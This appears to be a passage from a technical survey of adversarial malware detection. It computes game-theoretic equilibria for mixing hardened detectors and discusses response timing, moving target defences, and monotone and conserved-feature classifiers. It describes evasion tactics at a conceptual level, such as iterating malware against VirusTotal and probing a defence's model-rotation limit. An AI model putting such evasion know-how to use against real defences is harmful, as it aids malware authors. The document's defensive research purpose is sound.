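Neither side keeps the last move in a continuing contest, so how long each response goes unanswered matters more than who responded last. Hu and Tan argue that this timing favours the attacker. A defender has to collect altered samples, label them, retrain and release an update while the samples keep spreading. The attacker then needs only a copy of the new detector, some queries and a short retraining.

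According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and revise them until no product detects them. They can therefore finish their turn before any victim sees the malware. Defenders usually retrain on newly labelled samples, and expert labelling is slow and expensive. Jurečková and colleagues warn that the delay and cost of retraining "create exploitable windows".

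Suppose the defender's turn takes $D$ days, from the arrival of evasive samples to the moment when users have a hardened detector. The attacker's turn takes $A$ days, from that moment to the arrival of new evasive samples. Each cycle lasts $A + D$ days, and the detector is exposed for $D$ of them, so the exposed share of the time is

$$\frac{D}{A+D}$$

| Defender's turn | Attacker's turn | Share of time exposed |
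|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 88% |
| 7 days | 2 days | 78% |
| 2 days | 2 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 14 days | 50% |
| 2 days | 14 days | 13% |

Against a fast attacker, a defender who halves a two-week turn gains only ten points.

The harm from exposure also depends on the miss rates. Suppose the detector misses 40% of malware after the attacker's turn and 5% after the defender's. If the defender takes 14 days to respond and the attacker takes 2, the average miss rate is $(14 \times 40\% + 2 \times 5\%)/16 \approx 36\%$. Halving the defender's response time to 7 days lowers it to 32%. Keeping the 14-day response time but hardening the detector so that it misses only 20% after the attacker's next turn lowers it to 18%. In this example, the defender gains far more from a detector that is harder to evade than from faster updates.

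The defender can also avoid part of the delay. In the hardening loops described so far, the defender runs the attack in-house on known malware, so no one has to collect the altered samples or have experts label them. The defender can run several private rounds before a single release. The attacker can still examine the released detector before choosing samples, but may gain less from doing so.

### How fast malware authors respond in practice

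The clearest dated case is Adload, a family of Mac adware (software that forces advertising on users). Apple's built-in scanner, XProtect, detects it with fixed signature rules. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple declares war on Adload malware* (2024) recounts that Apple first added rules for two Adload variants in August 2017 and updated its rules nine times between September 2023 and late April 2024. One of the April updates added 74 rules, and SentinelOne's *macOS Adload* reports that dozens of new samples were evading them little more than a week later.

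The nine updates in that period came about three and a half weeks apart on average. If every update caught all current variants and Adload always needed about a week to respond, Macs would have been exposed roughly two thirds of the time. Both assumptions are crude, so this is only a rough estimate.

Both sides moved faster in a 2021 contest over the certificates that mark Mac software as coming from a registered developer. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Apple revoked the certificates of Adload samples within days, and sometimes hours, of their appearance on VirusTotal. SentinelLabs saw samples with fresh certificates "within a matter of hours and days". Getting a new certificate is easier than altering a program until a trained detector mislabels it, though, so such a detector might have stayed effective longer.

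A more recent case involves COLDRIVER, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. Shields (2025), in *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be*, reports for Google's threat intelligence group that COLDRIVER was using new malware families five days after the public disclosure of its LOSTKEYS malware in May 2025. Google hasn't seen LOSTKEYS since. Shields notes that nobody knows how long the replacements had been in development, so the group may have had them ready before the disclosure. The five days are therefore the time COLDRIVER took to switch, which can be short for a group with malware in reserve even if that malware took a long time to write. COLDRIVER was also reacting to a publication, not necessarily to a new detector.

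Defenders can also be slow to undo an attacker's response. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) altered malware in ways that evaded 11 antivirus products 83.8% of the time on average, then retested the samples on seven of those products as the vendors released updates. After seven months, evasion had fallen by only 7.3 percentage points on average and by 16.1 points for Windows Defender, which had the largest drop. But the experiments took place in isolated environments, so the vendors probably never received the samples. The result is therefore weak evidence of how vendors respond to malware they know about. It suggests that routine updates rarely fix a weakness by accident, and that defenders may not start responding until someone finds a sample. An attacker who sends malware to only a few victims could stay undetected for a long time.

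None of these cases is known to have involved hardening a trained classifier. They make it plausible that attackers can respond within days or weeks, but they don't support the near-instant response that Hu and Tan describe.

### When a response costs too much

An attacker who responds last wins only if a successful response exists and the attacker can find it with the effort available. A detector close to the min-max goal would leave almost nothing to find, and even against a weaker one the search may take too much effort. In Jurečková and colleagues' experiment, the one attack program they used moved last against the final detectors and almost always failed, and its query counts rose steeply for one family. PANTS-BB, Amoeba and BAP also moved last in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and none ended above 18%.

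Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, ran a contest on a closed network of virtual machines in which the defence shuts down the malware it finds. None of the nine variants of an adaptive program survived an early round, and the first variant to survive reliably and complete its tasks came in the fourth generation. An attacker could take this as proof that persistence works, but a defender could point out that several generations failed first. The result needs independent confirmation because Luo built both sides alone and the surviving variant's record covers three runs. Luo also writes that nobody has yet observed self-evolving malware succeeding at scale, and that people still operate the most capable intrusions. Each response takes these people working time, not just another training epoch.

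Exposure time also affects the attacker's budget. Suppose a new evasive version costs $5,000 to develop and earns $1,000 for each day that the detector misses it. If the defender takes 14 days to respond, the attacker makes $9,000 in profit. If the defender takes only 4 days, the attacker loses $1,000 on every version and has no financial reason to continue, even if it could always develop another version that evades the detector. A criminal business such as an adware distributor may well give up. A state-backed group that wants access to one person's files might pay anyway.

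## The view that each side should choose its round at random

On this view, when each side must choose without seeing the other's choice, a defender with several detectors should draw one at random, with probabilities set so that no batch of samples is an especially good choice for the attacker. The attacker should draw a batch in the same way. Novo and Morla's cross-round tables give the miss rates needed to calculate how much this would help. Novo and Morla didn't solve the games, so the solutions below are this reference's own calculations. In each game, the defender picks one of six detectors, the attacker picks unmodified malware or one of five altered batches, and the attacker's payoff is the miss rate.

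### Solving the "keep latest" game

Under "keep latest", the worst miss rates for detectors 0 to 5 are 100%, 90.2%, 78.6%, 85.4%, 59.8% and 55.3%. The defender's best fixed choice is therefore detector 5, which misses at most 55.3% of any batch. Fixed choices are even worse for the attacker. For every altered batch, some detector misses at most 0.2%, so the attacker's best fixed choice is unmodified malware, of which every detector misses at least 2.7%.

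Between 2.7% and 55.3%, the outcome depends on who guesses better. Suppose the defender runs detector 5 and each side then answers the other's last choice:

- Samples 2 do best against detector 5 (55.3%).
- Detector 3 does best against samples 2 (0.1%).
- Samples 1 do best against detector 3 (85.4%).
- Detector 2 does best against samples 1 (0.1%, tied with detector 1).
- Samples 5 do best against detector 2 (78.6%).
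- Detector 5 does best against samples 5 (0.2%), which closes the cycle.

The equilibrium uses exactly the three detectors and three batches in this cycle.

| | Samples 1 | Samples 2 | Samples 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 78.6% |
| Detector 3 | 85.4% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Detector 5 | 18.4% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Let $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_5$ be the probabilities of running each detector. The defender wants all three batches to have the same expected miss rate $v$, in percent:

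$$
\begin{aligned}
0.1\,p_2 + 85.4\,p_3 + 18.4\,p_5 &= v\\
0.2\,p_2 + 0.1\,p_3 + 55.3\,p_5 &= v\\
78.6\,p_2 + 32.1\,p_3 + 0.2\,p_5 &= v
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second line from each of the others removes $v$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
-0.1\,p_2 + 85.3\,p_3 - 36.9\,p_5 &= 0\\
78.4\,p_2 + 32.0\,p_3 - 55.1\,p_5 &= 0
\end{aligned}
$$

These give $p_2 \approx 0.526\,p_5$ and $p_3 \approx 0.433\,p_5$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so $p_5 \approx 0.51$, $p_2 \approx 0.27$ and $p_3 \approx 0.22$. The value $v$ is 28.3%.

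The same method applied to the columns gives the attacker rounded probabilities of 0.20 for samples 1, 0.45 for samples 2 and 0.36 for samples 5. Each of the three detectors then misses 28.3% of the samples.

Neither side would gain by choosing differently. Against the defender's mixture, 6.0% of unmodified malware gets through, as do 16.7% of samples 3 and 2.0% of samples 4, all below 28.3%. Against the attacker's mixture, detector 0 misses 95.3%, detector 1 misses 51.8% and detector 4 misses 43.4%, all above 28.3%. The two mixtures are therefore an equilibrium of the full game.

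Random choice roughly halves the defender's worst-case miss rate, from 55.3% to 28.3%. Most of this gain doesn't depend on exact probabilities, since running detectors 2, 3 and 5 equally often keeps the worst case to 37.0%. A defender who wants to maintain only two detectors can keep it to 32.6% by running detector 2 about 41% of the time and detector 5 the rest. Even so, 28.3% is about ten times the original detector's miss rate on unmodified malware.

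### What it is worth to see the other side's choice

The table below gives the miss rate under each reuse rule when one side sees the other's choice and when neither does. It assumes that a side whose choice is visible knows this and picks its safest option.

| | Replace | Keep latest | Keep all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the detector | 93.4% | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 53.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
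| Defender sees the batch | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Under "keep latest", seeing the detector is worth 27.0 points to the attacker, and seeing the batch is worth 25.6 points to the defender.

A side that knows its opponent's round may do better by choosing a different one. An attacker who knows that the defender runs detector 5 should send samples 2 rather than the newest batch, samples 5, because only 0.2% of samples 5 get through. Samples 6, which would target detector 5 directly, would probably work even better, but Novo and Morla never made them.

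That omission makes detector 5, which the defender's mixture uses about half the time, look better than it is. If detector 5 is removed, every remaining detector has faced a direct attack. The value of the game is then 37.9%, and the defender uses detector 4 63% of the time, detector 3 26% and detector 2 11%. The true value of a game that includes samples 6 could be lower than 37.9% but not lower than 28.3%, since an extra option can't hurt the attacker.

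The mixture that provides this guarantee can also do worse than a single detector against a predictable attacker. If the attacker always sends the newest batch, the mixture misses 28.3% of it, while detector 5 alone would miss 0.2%. A defender with good evidence of what is arriving should use it, though the attacker may notice and switch.

### The other two reuse rules

Randomness helps most under "replace". Every detector has a worst case of at least 93.4%, while the exact value of the game is 52.96%, with these probabilities:

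| Defender | Probability | Attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.498 | Unmodified malware | 0.374 |
| Detector 2 | 0.226 | Samples 2 | 0.133 |
| Detector 3 | 0.090 | Samples 3 | 0.109 |
| Detector 5 | 0.186 | Samples 5 | 0.384 |

Detector 1 is the only hardened detector that still recognises unmodified malware, so the defender needs to use it half the time. Either side would again do worse with its other choices. Detector 0 would miss 60.5% of the attacker's mixture and detector 4 would miss 89.1%, while samples 1 and 4 would evade the defender's mixture only 22.2% and 8.3% of the time.

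Under "keep all", choosing at random gains almost nothing. In the exact equilibrium, the detector side plays detector 4 except about once in 630 draws, when it plays detector 0. Detector 0 catches slightly more unmodified malware, but including it lowers the 3.1% value by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Changing the reuse rule therefore matters more than choosing at random. The best mixture under "keep latest" misses nine times as much as a single fixed detector under "keep all". This comparison is uncertain because the late detectors under "keep all" faced only a weak one-step attack. If a stronger attack got through them, the 3.1% miss rate would rise, and mixing might become useful under "keep all" too.

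### Why deterministic play may never settle

A finite table can lack an equilibrium in fixed choices simply because of the numbers in it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied whether this would still happen if the defender could train any detector. In their setting, the defender picks any classifier that gives each input a fixed label, and the attacker can move every sample by up to a distance $\varepsilon$.

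If the attacker faces no penalty for moving samples, a trivial equilibrium can exist. Pinot and colleagues give the example of two classes with bell-shaped distributions on a line. The attacker pushes every sample towards the boundary, including samples that can't cross it. The best boundary stays the same after this shift, so neither side has a reason to change.

The result changes as soon as attacking has a cost, however small. In one version, the attacker gains 1 for each misclassified sample and pays $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each sample it moves. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is then an equilibrium. The argument runs roughly as follows:

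1. The attacker now moves only samples that it can get across the boundary, which are those within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. This leaves a strip on the malicious side of the boundary with no malware in it.
3. Any benign samples in that strip are false alarms, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip as benign.
4. Malware that started in the strip no longer needs to move, so the old attack isn't the attacker's best response to the new classifier.

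Pinot and colleagues let the attacker move both classes, but these steps also work if only malware moves, provided there are some benign samples in the strip. The theorem assumes that both classes can appear anywhere in the feature space. If a wide gap separates the classes, the defender may gain nothing from relabelling, and a single detector can be the best choice, as detector 4 nearly is under "keep all".

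A second theorem is that some random mixture beats any given deterministic classifier. If $h_2$ is the best response to the best attack on a classifier $h_1$, then running $h_1$ with sufficiently high probability and $h_2$ otherwise gives a strictly lower worst-case loss than always running $h_1$. The mixture faces more kinds of attack, but an attack on one classifier tends to fail on the other. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a small diagram in which eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Adversarial training reduces the number to seven, and an even mixture reduces it to 6.5 on average. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is in general.

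### How much mixing helped in image recognition

Pinot and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained classifier that ran 80% of the time. For the other 20% they used a second classifier, trained on adversarial samples made against the first. Under a 100-step gradient attack aimed at the mixture, accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%.

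Their own figures suggest that this attack wasn't the best available. Suppose the first classifier is as robust as the one they used for comparison. An attacker who ignored the second classifier would then leave the first correct on 42% of images. Even if the second were always correct, the mixture's accuracy would be at most

$$0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%,$$

which is below the reported 55%. For a different attack with a larger permitted change, the same calculation gives at most 48%, while the reported accuracy is 53%. An attack that took both classifiers into account properly should do at least as well as one that ignores the second, so the real benefit of mixing must be smaller than 13 points and could be much smaller.

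Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, found a gain of just over one point on the same dataset. They trained up to four networks together, each on attacks against the current mixture. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. They ran each setup twice and kept the better run, so a one-point gain is hard to distinguish from luck. They also say that precise conclusions are difficult to draw.

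### When a mixed equilibrium exists, and how to find one

Meunier and colleagues' main contribution is theoretical. Pinot and colleagues had left open whether the game has an equilibrium once both sides can randomise. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't settle this because the players have infinitely many options.

Their introductory example shows why both sides need randomness. Half of all samples belong to class $-1$ and sit at position 0. The rest belong to class $+1$ and are split evenly between positions $-1$ and $1$. The attacker can move any sample by up to 1. One classifier assigns class $+1$ to everything left of $-1/2$, and the other to everything right of $1/2$. Each alone misclassifies every sample under attack. If the defender flips a coin between them, the attacker must choose whether to move each sample at 0 left or right, and each choice works only half the time, so the error rate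 drops from 100% to 75%.

If the attacker always moves these samples to the right, though, the defender can switch to the left-hand classifier and reduce the error rate to 50%. To prevent this, the attacker also has to flip a coin, and then neither side can improve on 75%.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the same balance is possible in general. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee by randomising equals the highest loss the attacker can guarantee:

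$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the defender's probability distribution over detectors $\theta$, and $Q$ is a distribution of altered samples that the attacker can produce. An approximate equilibrium always exists, and an exact one exists if the defender mixes a finite set of detectors. So a defender with six stored detectors has an optimal mixture when the attacker can use any permitted alteration, not just the batches in a table.

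To compute that mixture, Meunier and colleagues give a method that starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Find the attack that does the most damage to the current mixture.
2. Measure each detector's loss under that attack.
3. Lower the probabilities of detectors with a high loss, raise the others, and make sure the result still adds up to 1.

With $L$ detectors and a loss of at most $M$, the best mixture found in $T$ repetitions is within $2\delta + 2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum, where $\delta$ is the permitted error in step 1. For six detectors and a miss rate between 0 and 1, reducing the second term to five percentage points takes 9,600 repetitions. Step 1 is usually NP-hard. A variant replaces the search for the worst alteration with a smooth average over randomly sampled alterations, giving more weight to the damaging ones. This is easier to compute, but a random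 sample may contain none of the few alterations that evade detection.

This method only adjusts the probabilities of the detectors already in the stock, whereas the double oracle method adds new detectors as it goes. If all the detectors in the stock share a weakness, adjusting their probabilities won't remove it.

### NashAE, a traffic detector tuned by a game

In 2025, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues applied the game-theoretic approach to malware traffic in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*. The paper presents NashAE, which combines four standard classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network. A simulated attacker chooses how much weight to give each of several attack methods, and the defender chooses how much to give each classifier. They take turns adjusting their weights, the attacker to raise the evasion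 rate and the defender to lower it, until the weights settle. Each side searches with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which weights to try next.

The attacker develops its attacks against its own stand-in ensemble and changes only features that a sender could plausibly control. It leaves features of the victim's packets alone, keeps values within the range seen in real malware, and updates any features that depend on the ones it changed. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks still operate on feature vectors.

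NashAE detected about 80% of altered traffic on the CTU13 dataset and up to 75% on Datacon-EMT when tested against an attacker who adapts its mixture of methods. The abstract's claim of a detection rate 58% higher than advanced methods matches only the comparison with Omni, which detected 22% on CTU13. The other advanced rival, NashRL, also uses a game and was only 2.5 points behind NashAE on CTU13, but over 15 points behind on Datacon-EMT. The results suggest that preparing for an adaptive attacker helps a lot and that NashAE's particular method adds a smaller, less consistent improvement.

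NashAE is a weak test of random choice, however, because it appears to combine the four classifiers' outputs using the weights, and does not describe drawing one classifier at random. Once the weights settle, such an ensemble is a single fixed detector, and an attacker can search for samples that fool it. Pinot and colleagues stress this difference for their own method, since the majority overrules the other classifiers in a vote, while each classifier sometimes decides alone in a random draw. NashAE's equilibrium also covers only mixtures of the attack methods that the simulated attacker started with.

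### Repeated tries against a random defence

The 28.3% in the "keep latest" game applies to a single flow. Many attackers can try again, and how much this helps them depends on how often the defender redraws. Suppose the attacker gets three tries and needs only one flow to pass, and that the outcomes for different flows are independent once the detector is known.

| Attacker's three tries | One draw for all three | New draw for each try |
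|---|---|---|
| The same flow from samples 2 | 28% | 49% |
| One flow each from samples 1, 2 and 5 | 74% | 63% |

If the defender keeps one detector in place, the attacker gains nothing by resending the same flow but does very well by switching between batches, because each detector in the mixture is weak against at least one batch. Redrawing the detector for each flow makes switching less effective but gives a resent flow another chance to evade detection. It also gives benign flows more chances to cause a false alarm, since each detector will eventually check a harmless connection that repeats every day.

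If a detector stays in place, an attacker can also learn which one it is. If a flow from samples 5 passes, the probability that the defender is running detector 2 rises from 27% to 75%. Another flow from the same batch then has a 67% chance of passing. But with command-and-control traffic, every failed try may expose the infected machine, and malware that must keep many connections hidden needs all of them to pass. Retries are much less risky for an attacker who can test files privately before sending them to anyone.

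Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, measured the effect of retries on real detectors. They attacked four moving target defences, which change the model that answers over time, on two Android datasets and one Windows dataset, using about 230 malware samples from each. Their repeat evasion rate is the number of times out of 100 that a sample that had already evaded the defence would evade it again.

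Three of the four had a repeat evasion rate of 100%, so a sample that worked once kept working. The exception was StratDef, which Rashid and Such had designed themselves (*StratDef*, 2022). It selects a varied set of models and draws one for each prediction, with probabilities that are equal, set by a rule of thumb or derived from a game. In the attack that used stand-in models, its average repeat evasion rate was 95% on the Drebin dataset, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on the Windows dataset. At 53%, an average successful sample would have about a 90% chance of getting through at least once in three independent tries.

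Another defence, MTDeep, also derives its probabilities from a game, in which the defender commits to a mixture and the attacker responds. On malware, its optimiser always put all the probability on a single model, which made it a fixed detector. Using a single model can be the correct solution of a game, as "keep all" nearly shows. But that solution protects only against the attacks the designers included in the game, and Rashid and Such easily evaded MTDeep with other attacks.

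### Samples that fool the whole stock

Choosing a detector at random helps only if samples that fool one detector fail against others. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on CTU13, this depended on which detector the samples were made against. Samples made against the decision tree fooled logistic regression only 4% of the time, but samples made against logistic regression fooled the tree 82% of the time. Choosing at random between these two would have done little against an attacker who made samples against logistic regression.

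An attacker can also aim for samples that fool many detectors at once. Rashid and Such trained four different stand-in models and used only samples that fooled at least three of them. On the two Android datasets, evasion was above 65% against most defences, compared with about 50% for attacks without this check. StratDef held up much better on AndroZoo, with evasion below 1%. Model variety evidently matters, but an attacker with many queries still evaded StratDef on AndroZoo by adding features from benign apps step by step, using the defence's responses as a guide.

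The largest gap in the "keep latest" game is probably that it contains no attack on the mixture as a whole, because each of Novo and Morla's batches targets one detector. An attacker who knows detectors 2, 3 and 5 could search for flows that fool all three, and if many such flows exist, the game's value is well above 28.3%. A simple test would be to attack the mixture directly with a multi-step method, add the results as a new column, and solve the game again.

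### Leaked probabilities and leaked draws

The defender's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the attacker can't see which detector is drawn. An attacker who sees every draw from the equilibrium mixture can answer detector 2 with samples 5, detector 3 with samples 1 and detector 5 with samples 2. The average miss rate is then 68.2%, worse than the 55.3% from always running detector 5. With these probabilities, randomising still gives a lower miss rate than always running detector 5 if the attacker learns fewer than about two thirds of the draws.

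Attackers may be able to learn when a defence changes without breaking in. Rashid and Such sent the same sample thousands of times to Morphence, a defence that replaces its models after a set number of queries. The answers changed at intervals that suggested a limit of 1,000 queries or fewer. An attacker who knows the limit can finish the search before the models change. Rashid and Such recommend that a defence change on a schedule that doesn't depend on what users send, and that designers assume the defence's settings will leak.

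### False alarms and the cost of altering malware

The solved games count only misses, but detectors also differ in false alarms, and altering malware takes effort. Both costs fit into the game. Let $m_{ij}$ be the miss rate of detector $i$ on batch $j$, $c_i$ the cost of detector $i$'s false alarms and $d_j$ the cost of producing batch $j$, all in the same units. The false alarm cost is the same whatever the attacker sends, so it doesn't affect which batch is best, and the attacker's cost likewise doesn't affect which detector is best. The equilibrium strategies are therefore the same as in a zero-sum game with entries

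$$m_{ij} + c_i - d_j.$$

Suppose detector 3 in the "keep latest" game causes extra false alarms that are as bad as 10 points of misses. The defender still uses it with probability 22%, but the attacker sends samples 1, detector 3's weak spot, 9% of the time rather than 20%, and the game's value rises from 28.3% to 30.5%. The defender should drop detector 3 altogether only if the extra false alarms are worse than about 19 points of misses.

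False alarms can easily reach that scale. If one flow in a thousand is malicious and one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, each percentage point in the false alarm rate is as bad as 10 points in the miss rate. The false alarm rates for the five rounds are unknown, but in Novo and Morla's test of single hardenings, precision fell from 92.7% to as low as about 86%. On their balanced data, that means false alarms on up to about 16% of benign flows, compared with 7.3% before hardening. Differences that large between rounds could change which detectors belong in the mixture.

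Only 6.0% of unmodified malware gets past the "keep latest" mixture, 22.3 points less than for the altered batches. If altering a flow takes more effort than that gain is worth, the attacker should leave the malware as it is. This may be the case, since all five batches use changes that Novo and Morla consider impracticable. If the attacker uses only unmodified malware, the defender's best choice is the original detector.

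### Probabilities calculated from one run

The equilibrium calculation assumes that each miss rate is exact, but each comes from a single training run. Even if the true miss rates differ from those in the table by up to 9 percentage points, the "keep latest" mixture still has a miss rate of at most 37.3%, because an average can't change by more than the largest change in the numbers being averaged. That is well below the worst-case miss rate of any fixed detector in the table.

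A defender can repeatedly test its existing detectors on its own batches, so chance differences between runs matter less for them. Larger errors are possible if the attacker ran a separate series, because the defender can't test its detectors on those batches, and the near-zero entries that the mixture relies on may not hold for them. The defender could run several independent series, test its detectors on the samples from all of them, and choose the probabilities that do best against the enlarged table.

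## The view that the detector should ignore what the attacker can change

Choosing at random doesn't help if the attacker can change a property that all the detectors rely on. A fifth view is that, before the contest starts, the defender should base the detector on properties that the attacker can't change, or can't change in a direction that helps the attacker. The first attack would then produce no adversarial samples, so neither side would have any rounds to choose from.

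### An equilibrium that gives manipulable features no weight

Alternating best responses can cycle forever in the linear game that Balcan and colleagues studied, where the attacker can shift class averages of $\pm\mu_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The game does have an equilibrium, though, which they construct as follows:

1. On features with averages larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker shifts each class by the full $\varepsilon$ towards the other. Some difference between the classes remains.
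2. On manipulable features, the attacker shifts each class by exactly its own average, so both classes now average zero.
3. The defender's best response gives the manipulable features zero weight. They no longer help to separate the classes, and any weight on them would add to the penalty.
4. With zero weight on those features, nothing the attacker does to them affects the score, so no other attack does more damage.

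The attacker in this equilibrium erases the manipulable features but doesn't reverse them, as the full shift in alternating play does.

Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same detector, which gives zero weight to features the attacker can change. In a zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium is also a best response to the opponent's strategy from another. If two equilibria had different detectors, both would therefore be optimal against the same attack, but the penalty on large weights leaves only one optimum. Pinot and colleagues found no equilibrium in fixed strategies because their game penalizes the attacker for each sample it moves, which Balcan and colleagues' game does not.

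The defender can reach this detector without playing any rounds, by training on the worst-case loss as Balcan and colleagues did for their comparison detector. With the formula for the most damaging shift inserted, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a feature improves the margin by at most $|\mu_i|$ on average, and the attack takes away $\varepsilon$. A manipulable feature therefore never pays for itself. In Balcan and colleagues' invented data, each weak feature averages 0.01 and the attack takes away 0.02. The reliable feature, which is right 70% of the time, averages 0.4 and keeps 0.38.

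In the earlier two-feature example, "keep all" slowly approached the same kind of answer, with almost no weight on the feature the attacker could reverse. Direct training reaches that kind of answer in one step, but it needs a formula for the worst attack. No such formula exists for neural networks, and Balcan and colleagues leave that case to future work. Direct training can also greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered data, as it did in their experiment.

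### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Malware authors can often add content to a file or a connection more easily than they can remove it. A detector can exploit this asymmetry. Write $x \le x'$ if no feature is lower in $x'$ than in $x$. A detector with score $f$ is monotone if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

If raising a feature's value can never lower the detector's maliciousness score, and the attacker can only raise values, then any malware the detector catches stays detected, however much the attacker adds.

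The invented traffic detector from the beginning used duration and packet count, with $z = -4x_1 + 3x_2$, and caught the malicious flow at $(0.3, 0.8)$. An attacker who stretches the duration to 0.7 lowers $z$ from 1.2 to $-0.4$, below the threshold of zero, and evades detection. A monotone detector can't give duration a negative weight, so suppose it uses $z = 3x_2 - 2$ instead. The flow now scores 0.4 at any duration, and extra packets only raise the score.

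The monotone detector does worse on other flows. The original detector passes a long benign flow at $(0.9, 0.75)$, but the monotone one gives it 0.25 and raises a false alarm. Changing the constant from 2 to 2.3 removes that false alarm, but the detector then misses a short malicious flow at $(0.1, 0.7)$, which the original caught easily. Long duration was evidence that a flow was benign, and the monotone detector can't use it.

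*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives two routes to robustness. The defender can use any classifier with features that are hard to change, or a monotone classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. The paper also shows that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of the features. This follows easily, because if no permitted change can turn a malicious label into a benign one, the label itself can serve as the processed feature. The equivalence means that a defender can require monotonicity without losing accuracy compared with other robust detectors. The right features are hard to find, and the paper proposes learning the processing together with the monotone classifier.

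### How much detection the early versions gave up

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied the idea to Windows programs. For each type of yes-or-no feature, they asked whether an attacker could easily change it, and in which direction. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts or the metadata in its header. They kept the rest, such as imported library functions, which an attacker can add freely but can't easily remove. A trusted digital signature is the reverse, easy to remove but hard to obtain. A monotone detector can therefore still use evidence that a program is benign if malware authors can't fake it.

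Incer and colleagues kept eight of 13 feature categories, one of them only in part, and trained and tested monotone boosted trees on more than a million programs. The detector caught 62% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% compared with a regular classifier that used all the features. They call this drop the "cost of security". It reflects both the removed features and the monotone constraint, so it doesn't show which did more harm.

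Other researchers tried variations in the same year. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started from a neural network without negative weights, which is fully resistant to additions, and then relaxed the restriction to regain accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone models to logs of what a program does while running. New log lines can't lower the score, so harmless-looking activity can't hide an earlier malicious action. Microsoft explains on its security blog that attackers can't evade monotone models by adding clean features to malware and have to remove malicious ones.

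How much performance a detector loses this way varies a great deal with the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone boosted trees had an average accuracy of 99% on a small collection of PDF files, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary neural network. The difference in false alarms may be much larger. The neural network raised them on 0.07% of benign files, while the paper gives only "under 2%" for the monotone trees. If the rate was close to 2%, the trees raised almost thirty times as many.

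### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, look for features that the malware needs, which is less blunt than dropping every changeable feature. They call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. One example is the entry in a PDF file that runs a script when the document opens.

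Conserved features aren't necessarily the ones that best predict malware. A missing author name is a strong clue that a PDF is malicious, because many attackers don't bother to fill it in, but any attacker could. Some structures that a malicious script depends on also appear in benign files, so they barely help to tell the two apart. Tong and colleagues found that standard statistical methods for selecting features don't identify the conserved ones, so they wrote a separate algorithm that does.

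They tested four PDF detectors against EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file, then runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious. SL2013 and Hidost use the structure of the file, and the two versions of PDFRate mostly use its content and metadata. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that evaded each detector. "Simulated attack" means hardening against changes to feature vectors.

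| Detector | No hardening | Hardened on simulated attack | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 84% | 38% | 4% |
| Hidost | 98% | 30% | 2% |
| PDFRate, numeric features | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 0% | 0% | not needed |

The two PDFRate detectors are the best evidence here for this view. They use the same 135 features, but one records numbers such as counts and positions, while the other records only whether each value is zero. Switching from numbers to these yes-or-no values reduced evasion from 98% to 0% without any hardening. The numeric version needed ten rounds of retraining on EvadeML to reduce evasion to 4%. The yes-or-no version remained highly accurate on unaltered files. Tong and colleagues call the result a great surprise, so it did not come from a deliberate design that others could copy.

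Hidost shows why such designs need to be tested before they are trusted. Its designers merged features with similar meanings, partly to make SL2013 harder to evade, and cut the number of features from 6,087 to 961. EvadeML succeeded against Hidost more often than against SL2013.

For the structural detectors, Tong and colleagues improved the simulated attack by preventing it from changing conserved features, so the detector no longer trained on altered "malware" that couldn't have worked. Hardening on simulated attacks then became effective for these detectors too. With this approach, the defender can keep the changeable features but still needs rounds of hardening.

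### MalSets: keeping the strongest evidence

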